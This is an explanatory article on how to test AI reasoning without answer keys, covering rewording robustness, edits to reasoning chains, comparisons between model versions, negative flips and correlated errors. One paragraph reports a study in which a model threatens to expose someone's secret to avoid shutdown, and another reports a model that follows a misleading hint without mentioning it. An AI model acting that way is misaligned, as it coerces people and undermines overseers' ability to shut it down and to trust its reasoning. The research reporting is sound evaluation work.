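| Model | Average similarity to reference | Average change in score | Stable responses |
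|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger Hermes model gave more stable responses than the smaller one, although its average change was bigger. The larger gpt-oss model did better on both measures.

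The similarity score is also a weak measure of reasoning. Two solutions could have almost the same wording and nearly equal scores even if one ends in 20 bits and the other in 19, while a correct solution by an unusual method could score badly. And the researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This limit may have cut off some reasoning models before they answered, since the chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens on hard mathematics problems.

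The contrastive version lowered the average score of every model, by between 0.088 and 0.449. De Zarzà and colleagues say that it doesn't strictly preserve meaning and include it as a stress test, yet the stability rates appear to count it. (They match whole numbers of responses out of 152, which is 19 problems times all eight versions.)

Rerunning the unchanged problems was meant to measure ordinary variation, but a single extra run of 19 problems gives only a rough baseline. The researchers found that each model's score changes differed between kinds of rewrite by more than chance would explain. The contrastive version alone could have caused this, so the result doesn't show that harmless rewording affected scores.

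### The same question in many wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, covering 13 models and four question sets. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, while GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and software discarded any that were too close to the original wording or seemed to change its meaning. The researchers turned off random word choice.

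Each answer was labelled correct or incorrect, or declined if the model chose not to answer a factual question. A mismatch means the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model.

| Questions | Model | Correct on original | Correct on every wording | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
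| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| | Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| | Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| | Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.1% | 47.1% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 4.9% |
| | Qwen-3 1.7B | 80.7% | 52.6% | 11.9% |

Overall accuracy hid most of these changes. On SimpleQA, taking the majority label across paraphrases made GPT-4.1 lose the correct answer on about 4.3% of questions and gain it on about 4.4%, so its accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

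Two runs can mismatch without contradicting each other, as when one gives a wrong answer and the other gives none. Most of Qwen-3 1.7B's mismatches on SimpleQA must be of this kind, because it got almost nothing right. The mismatch rate also leaves out contradictions between two different wrong answers to a factual question, because both get the same label. These labels require an answer key, so a tester without one would have to compare the answers directly.

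The GSM8K figures in the column for every wording need particular caution. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases agreed with the software's judgment 92.4% of the time. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had eight, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. A model could then be marked wrong on that wording without having made a mistake. Average accuracy across wordings fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, weak and strong, which is roughly what a fixed share of bad paraphrases would produce.

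Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter paraphrase filter, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They say their conclusions didn't change. Inconsistency rates barely moved for weaker models but fell for the strongest ones, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the apparent inconsistency of strong models on easy mathematics.

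Longer reasoning made the Qwen-3 models more consistent on mathematics but not always on facts. With extended reasoning, the 8B model answered 94.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly in every wording, up from 75.5%. On SimpleQA, its mismatch rate rose from 16.3% to 20.2%, and the 14B and 32B models also got worse. One plausible explanation is that longer reasoning lets a model check a calculation by redoing it but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

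### Changing a step and watching what follows

To find out which steps a conclusion depends on, researchers can edit a chain and have the model continue from there. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* with nine open models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as paraphrasing the chain so far. Others inserted random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false fact or a faulty step. Each model then continued its own edited chain eight times.

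The models usually recovered. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer on nearly every problem. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better. Recovering from random noise or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the chain.

These results count against the assumption that any error ruins the answer, but they probably overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, and some of the inserted errors may not have been errors. In one example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than 9N. The "wrong" step shown in the paper is that the new number is 500 + N and is 12 less than 9N, which is correct and leads straight to the answer, 64.

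Paraphrasing the chain lowered accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. Von Recum and colleagues found that the paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which often come before a model corrects itself. A sentence can therefore affect the conclusion even if it contains no part of the argument.

Bogdan and colleagues measured the influence of individual sentences. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect chain for each. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, and from the second group they used those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. If p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and q(a) is the share when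 the model replaces it, the sentence's importance is

Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a)),

added up over all the answers. It is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference. Suppose that 90% of runs end in 19 and 10% in 20 when a sentence stays, but 40% and 60% when it goes. Its importance is then about 0.75.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. In the 66666 problem, the chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model was working toward the wrong answer of 20 bits. The chance jumped at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. The calculations that followed were necessary, but the model would nearly always carry them out once it had decided to convert.

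An older method makes the model answer immediately after each sentence. It ranks calculations as the most important steps and misses sentence 13, because the model hasn't yet worked out the answer at that point. These findings come mainly from 20 chains by one model, so the ranking may differ elsewhere. Still, they are a reason to restart the chain both before and after the model chooses a method. Continuations that begin after the choice will mostly follow the same plan, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the plan was sound.

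A model may write a deleted step again later in the chain, so in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers kept regenerating the chain until the deleted idea stayed out. They studied scenarios in which a model threatens to expose someone's secret to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that planned the threat were harder to remove and affected it more. In the same scenarios, sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other chains changed the decision much less than similar sentences the model had generated in context. Experiments that insert outside text may therefore understate how much a step matters, at least in decisions of this kind.

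Sometimes no single step in a chain is responsible for the final answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept progressively longer parts of the beginning of the chain, and had the model finish it 100 times from each point. The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was kept, and the increase was usually gradual.

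A tester who checks such a chain one claim at a time might find every claim true, because the bias can be in which facts the model mentions and when it reconsiders. For example, the word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Running the whole problem with and without the hint reveals this influence, which checking each claim separately would miss.

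## What does comparing an old and a new reasoning procedure show?

When a developer replaces a reasoning procedure, a differential test shows which answers changed, but someone still has to work out whether each change was an improvement.

A new reasoning procedure should change some of the old one's answers. If the old procedure gets 5% of problems wrong and the new one gets none wrong, they must disagree on that 5%. A developer who treated every disagreement as a failure would therefore reject every improvement in accuracy. Comparison is easier when engineers tidy up ordinary software, because the output should stay the same and any difference is a possible bug.

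### Running the comparison

The two procedures should differ only in the part under study. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by sending requests that were identical except for the model's name. If they had also rewritten the prompts, they couldn't have told which change caused a different answer.

Some disagreements are due to chance, so the tester needs several runs of each procedure. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, then compared the results with a single run of each model. The single runs pointed to a change on 329 questions, but the ten runs showed no reliable change on 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the success rate had reliably changed. If a model's success rate on a question falls from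 90% to 60%, it still usually gets the question right, so one run of each version will often show no difference.

The tester then sorts the remaining disagreements. The table uses the earlier question about how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19.

| Old answer | New answer | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | Gain |
| 19 | 20 | Loss |
| 20 | 17 | Both wrong |
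| 19 | Nineteen bits | Difference of wording |

Some disagreements won't fit any of these categories. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) examines cases where AI systems disagreed with an answer key. It has separate categories for cases with too little information to settle and cases where the answer key was wrong.

Whether a difference in wording matters depends on who uses the answer. Xu and Wu tested how well the models followed precise instructions about their output. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored surface formatting. The change would have made almost no difference to a person reading the answers, but a program that needs the exact format would have failed more often. The tester should therefore decide beforehand which differences count.

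### What the disagreement rate implies

Suppose each problem has exactly one right answer. The shares of problems that the old and new procedures get wrong are e_old and e_new, and d is the share on which they give different answers.

Whenever the new procedure is wrong, either the old one gave the same wrong answer or the two disagree. So the new error rate can't exceed e_old + d. The same argument with the procedures swapped shows that e_old can't exceed e_new + d. And whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so d can't exceed e_old + e_new. Together these give

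|e_old − d| ≤ e_new ≤ e_old + d.

The disagreement rate alone doesn't show whether the new procedure is more or less accurate than the old one. Suppose the old procedure gets 5% of the problems wrong and the new one gives a different answer on 8%. The new error rate is then between 3% and 13%. It is 3% if the new procedure corrects every old mistake and makes new ones on 3% of the problems. It is 13% if the new procedure repeats every old mistake and gets another 8% of the problems wrong.

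A low disagreement rate narrows the range of possible error rates for the new procedure. If the old procedure is wrong on 5% of cases and the two disagree on 1%, the new procedure's error rate must be between 4% and 6%. If they never disagree, it is exactly 5%, because the new procedure makes all the same mistakes.

If some problems have several right answers, the new procedure's error rate in the example could be below 3%, even zero. The upper limit still holds as long as the tester counts two answers as agreeing only when both are right or both are wrong.

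The calculation also requires the old procedure's error rate on these particular problems. Its track record comes from problems that somebody managed to check, which are often shorter and easier. A procedure that gets 5% of those wrong might get 20% of the harder ones wrong. With the same 8% disagreement, the new error rate would then be between 12% and 28%. If the tester knows nothing about the old error rate, they can conclude only that the two error rates add up to at least 8%, so at least one procedure is wrong on 4% or more of the problems.

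A comparison on easy problems can also understate how much an update breaks. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong after updates to small open models. In all five updates between models of roughly similar ability, this share was higher on the harder problems in MATH than on the school-level problems in GSM8K. From Llama 3 to 3.1 it was 8.1% on GSM8K and 20.0% on MATH, and from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 it was 23.6% on GSM8K and 55.2% on MATH.

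### Judging only the disagreements

If both procedures give the same answer to a problem, they are both right or both wrong, so the problem can't affect the difference between their scores. To find the change in accuracy, people therefore need to judge only the disagreements. The change is

(problems only the new procedure got right − problems only the old one got right) / all problems.

Suppose the old and new procedures disagree on 80 of 1,000 problems, and judges find that the new one was right on 50, the old one on 20 and neither on 10. Accuracy has risen by (50 − 20) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points, and the judges didn't have to check the other 920 problems.

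The level of accuracy is still unknown. It rose from 94% to 97% if all 920 shared answers are right, and from 2% to 5% if they are all wrong.

The judges' decisions also bear on the old procedure's track record, because they show that it was wrong on at least 60 of the 1,000 problems (50 where only the new procedure was right and 10 where both were wrong). A procedure with a 5% error rate would make about 50 mistakes. Chance could explain ten more, but any mistakes on problems where both procedures gave the same answer would add to the total.

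The 3-point rise applies to these 1,000 problems. If they are a random sample of the problems the developer cares about, the 95% confidence interval for the change on all such problems is about 1.4 to 4.6 points.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, compared pairs of yes/no classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting network attacks. On average, two classifiers disagreed on about 55 of 500 cases, so the other 445 or so weren't needed to find the difference in accuracy.

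They also show that the shortcut fails for the F1 score, which people often use when the cases they are looking for are rare. F1 is

2 × correct "yes" answers / (cases that are really "yes" + cases the classifier calls "yes").

In their example, two classifiers label ten cases, four of which are really "yes". They disagree on three cases, where A says "yes" and B says "no", and only one of the three is really "yes". They both say "yes" to three other cases and "no" to the remaining four. B has one more right answer than A, whatever the truth about the seven shared answers. But their F1 scores depend on where the other three real "yes" cases fall among those seven. If both classifiers found all three, A's F1 is 0.80 and B's is 0.86. If both missed all three, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0, so the ranking reverses.

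This could affect a comparison of two AI systems that search mathematical proofs for errors, if errors are rare and the developer compares the systems by F1. The judges would also have to check some answers on which the systems agree. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that checking about 75 of the 500 cases, including the disagreements, was enough on average to choose a classifier whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's. That guarantee covers only the cases in the test and assumes that the judges make no mistakes.

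Judging a disagreement can be easier than solving the problem, because the judge has two arguments to compare. In the example of 66666, one argument counts four bits for the leading digit and the other counts three, so the judge can go straight to that step. Hiding which answer came from the new procedure keeps the judge from favouring it.

Sometimes judges can settle only some of the disagreements. Suppose they settle 60 of the 80, with 40 won by the new procedure, 12 by the old and 8 by neither. The 20 open cases could all favour the old procedure or all favour the new one, so accuracy has risen by between 0.8 and 4.8 points. If the judges settle only 30, with 20 won by the new procedure, 6 by the old and 4 by neither, the change could be anything from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 6.4. The open cases may not split like the settled ones, because the new procedure may do worst on the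 cases that judges can't settle.

### Updates that break correct answers

An update can raise average accuracy and still make many previously right answers wrong. Researchers call each such change a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) measured negative flips in updated image classifiers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) also found them in updated language models, and found more when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

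Xu and Wu looked for negative flips in recent commercial models by asking each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as improved or worsened only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To check this method, they shuffled the results between the old and new models 1,000 times and found no false changes. The table shows the two consecutive updates.

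| Update | Questions | Change in accuracy | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
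| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Each comparison showed both gains and losses, as did the three direct comparisons between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models' answers often varied between runs and rejected several popular sets on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

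Other studies found a similar pattern in small models. Cacioli reports that from Llama 3 to 3.1, 11.0% of questions improved and 10.3% worsened, while accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Another analysis in the same paper gives larger counts for both, so the exact shares are uncertain. The new model did better on economics, law and psychology but worse on physics. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. On those tasks, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by just 0.05 points.

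Reported rates of negative flips can differ simply because researchers divide by different totals. When Sheng and Lu replaced Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. The new model got 274 questions wrong that the old one had got right, and about 520 changed in the other direction. Those 274 negative flips are

- 27.4% of the old model's 999 right answers, the measure that Sheng and Lu use
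- 9.1% of all the questions, the measure that Yan and colleagues use
- about 16% of the new model's errors, a measure proposed in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022).

A negative flip can occur without the model losing an ability, because the old model may have guessed the right answer. Most of these questions had ten options, and the old model got only a third of them right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about 22% of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. The new model would get most of those questions wrong if it guessed too. That could explain many of the 274 negative flips, but Sheng and Lu ran each model only once, so they couldn't separate lucky answers from reliable ones.

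### A test set that contained only primes

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which they asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, so it seemed to have become much worse at mathematics. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers of similar size, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

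The models usually didn't check the numbers. In one response, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it would need to try as divisors of 19,997, then skipped the divisions and declared that none of the primes worked. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

A simplified case shows how the choice of numbers produced the apparent collapse. Suppose the old version calls every number prime and the new one calls every number composite, so they always disagree. On 500 primes, every disagreement is a loss, and accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. If the test also includes 500 composite numbers, gains equal losses and both versions are 50% accurate. The judges could mark every disagreement correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from a test set made only of primes.

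The same study reported that the share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped the programs from running. Chen, Zaharia and Zou hadn't checked whether the code inside was correct, so they could have counted a difference of wording as a loss. (It was still a real problem for anyone whose software ran the output automatically.)

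The original figures for prime numbers also overstated the drop. Cacioli cites a 2024 version of the study in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

### When nobody can judge the disagreements

If the old and new models disagree on 8% of questions and nobody can judge which answers are right, accuracy could have risen or fallen by up to 8 points. A tester might still hope to find the questions that only the old model got right, for example by looking for ones where the new model is unsure or the two models differ sharply.

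Sheng and Lu tested several such warning signs. They scored each by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen question without one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One sign was how much the two models' probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question differed. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 among questions that the old model had got right. High scores are unsurprising for these questions, because any change from a right answer is a negative flip.

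A tester without an answer key can't pick out the questions that the old model got right. Across all the questions, the same sign scored only 0.67 to 0.77, because the models also differed sharply on questions that only the new model got right and on questions they both got wrong. The new model's confidence also became less useful, and its score fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three trials that used differences between the models as the warning sign, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points compared with always using the new model. They chose the warning sign for each trial after seeing how well it worked, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

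Choosing the procedure with fewer metamorphic violations can favour the less accurate one. In the LGMT experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek Reasoner the same pairs of logic problems with three different prompts. One asked only for the answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third also included worked examples. The table uses the answer key to sort the pairs.

| Result | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step with examples |
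|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 49.89% | 56.71% | 69.78% |
| Same wrong answer to both | 29.44% | 13.85% | 9.77% |
| Different answers (violation) | 20.67% | 29.44% | 20.45% |
| Accuracy on the original problems | 61.76% | 72.44% | 81.82% |

Telling the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, but also raised the violation rate by almost 9. The share of pairs in which the model was consistently wrong fell by about 16 points. Some of those pairs now had two right answers, and the rest had two different answers. When one of the two different answers is right, the model has improved on that pair, but the pair now counts as a violation. A tester without an answer key would see only the violation rate and might go back to the worse prompt.

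Adding worked examples as well brought the violation rate back almost exactly to its starting value, although accuracy was now 20 points higher. So two procedures can have nearly equal violation rates and very different accuracy.

In the other models, the violation rate didn't reliably rise or fall when accuracy changed. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy slightly, from 67.26% to 65.38%, and raised its violation rate from 20.48% to 25.43%. Giving o4-mini worked examples raised its accuracy from 68.07% to 77.71% and left its violation rate at about 22%. When Zhou and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 73.46% to 80.03% and its violation rate fell from 20.52% to 17.22%.

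At least one answer in each violating pair is wrong, so the error rate across all answers is at least half the violation rate. For DeepSeek Reasoner, this minimum rose from about 10% to 15% when it began to reason step by step, but its error rate on the original problems fell from 38% to 28%.

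## What does agreement prove when systems share mistakes?

Agreement between two systems is strong evidence for an answer if they seldom make the same mistakes. The evidence is much weaker if their errors are correlated, meaning that they get the same problems wrong more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two systems each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and every question has one correct answer. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they also choose evenly among the three wrong options, they pick the same one a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer for 1.3% of the questions. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is

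0.013 / (0.64 + 0.013) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that both systems find the same questions hard. They are both wrong on 12% of the questions, and they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each is still 80% accurate, so both must be right on 72%. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is now

0.072 / (0.72 + 0.072) ≈ 9%.

In general, let e be each system's error rate, b the share of questions on which both are wrong, and c the chance that two wrong answers coincide. An agreed answer is wrong with probability

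bc / (1 − 2e + b + bc).

The table keeps e at 20% and varies the other two.

| Both wrong | Wrong answers coincide | How often the systems agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Each system's error rate when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33% | 65% | 2.0% | 54% |
| 4% | 60% | 66% | 3.6% | 52% |
| 12% | 33% | 76% | 5.3% | 67% |
| 12% | 60% | 79% | 9.1% | 62% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 20% | They never disagree |

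More agreement isn't necessarily better. The systems in the fourth row agree more often than those in the first, but only because they share more mistakes, and their agreed answers are less reliable.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have argued about independence since the 1980s because of a technique called N-version programming. Several people each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output is accepted. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the technique to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

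The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers also proposed a testing shortcut: run two versions on many inputs and assume the output is correct whenever they agree. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

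The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

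Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the assumption that the programs fail independently.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while at least two programs in a group of three failed together on about 40 per million. If the failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together on fewer than two inputs per million (3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015). Engineers who relied on independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of at least twenty.

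Many of the faults behind these joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs, yet they produced wrong results on the same inputs. Two AI systems could likewise fail on the same problem through different faulty steps, so finding no faulty step in common doesn't show that their errors are independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

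Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics had found few identical faults in a later UCLA study, but they hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a larger experiment, led by NASA, with 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics was on the team that analysed them. Voting among three of those programs cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

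Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs produced different wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority has failed to do its job. That is fair for an anti-missile system, but a tester who compares outputs would notice the disagreement and wouldn't treat either output as confirmed. The 40 joint failures per million may therefore overstate how often two programs agreed on a wrong output.

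### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests can directly measure how often language models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

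More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models came from the same company or had the same architecture. According to their regression for Helm, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time.

These figures give the chance that wrong answers coincide, which is c in the formula above. They don't show how often both models are wrong, so the 12% in the example is an assumption.

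The questions may explain some of the shared errors. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, two systems with nothing in common will often choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that found the right answer appear to share an error, most often when the models are accurate. A tempting option still makes agreement less reliable, but replacing one of the models may not solve the problem.

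Models from different companies may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. A tester who relied on agreement between the two would have accepted wrong answers on about 22% of the questions, about as often as if they had trusted either model alone.

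### Three forecasters with similar errors

Two forecasters rarely give the same probability, so researchers look at whether their errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

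Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", but a high correlation between their errors doesn't by itself prove that they reason alike. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing each pick a random number between 40% and 60%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts are much too low when the event happens and much too high when it doesn't. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these are comparable only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

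The average errors are clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so a tester could conclude little from their agreement on a high probability. The negation check might catch this bias if a model overestimated the probabilities of both an event and its opposite.

Correlated errors limit the benefit of averaging, whatever the cause of the correlation. If the errors of three forecasts have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.77, averaging the forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated.

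The models were already old, and some had probably seen outcomes during training. Removing the questions where Spiro suspected this left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

### A majority that lost to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

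Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority vote's poor result to correlated errors. Weak models also contributed, since accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%. The majority vote was more accurate than all but the top four of the fifteen models.

Low individual accuracy can't explain the whole result, though. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 98% of the questions. The actual majority was right much less often.

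Flaws in the test caused some of the shared errors. Several questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, and one answer option gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or authoritative sources will be needed, because no way of combining the answers without an answer key can recover the group's knowledge. Their experiment shows this only for a simple majority vote. For example, they didn't report what happened when only the four best models voted.

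### Why disagreement tells more

When two systems disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong, however many mistakes they share. But the strength of agreement as evidence that they are right depends on how correlated their errors are, which the tester usually doesn't know.

In the table at the start of the section, agreement between two systems that are each 80% accurate lowers the chance of error from 20% to between 2% and 20%. Disagreement raises it to more than 50% for each system. When two equally accurate systems disagree, each one's chance of error can't be below 50%, because at least one answer is wrong and each system is equally likely to have given it.

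Engineers have used disagreement as an alarm in this way. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if the outputs differed too much, leaving backup procedures to take over. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Nobody had to know which program was right, because the response was safe whichever one was wrong.

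Comparing two systems' answers can't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. In the example with independent errors, someone who correctly judged every disagreement would find 93% of the first system's mistakes. In the example where both systems are wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, that person would find only 64%. The other 36% would be among the answers the systems agreed on, which nobody had checked.

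### One model's surprise at another's answer

A second model can provide a warning without answering the question. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer, then gave the question and answer to another. They recorded how likely the second model would have been to write each token of that answer. If it gave the tokens probabilities p₁ to p_T, its surprise is

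exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T ).

A one-token answer has a surprise of 2 if its probability is 0.5 and 100 if its probability is 0.01. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave 1942, with high confidence, as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5 7B assigned "1942" a low probability, which correctly marked the answer as suspicious.

Gorbett and Jana measured how often a signal ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. This is encouraging because the answering model's uncertainty gives little warning when it is confident but wrong.

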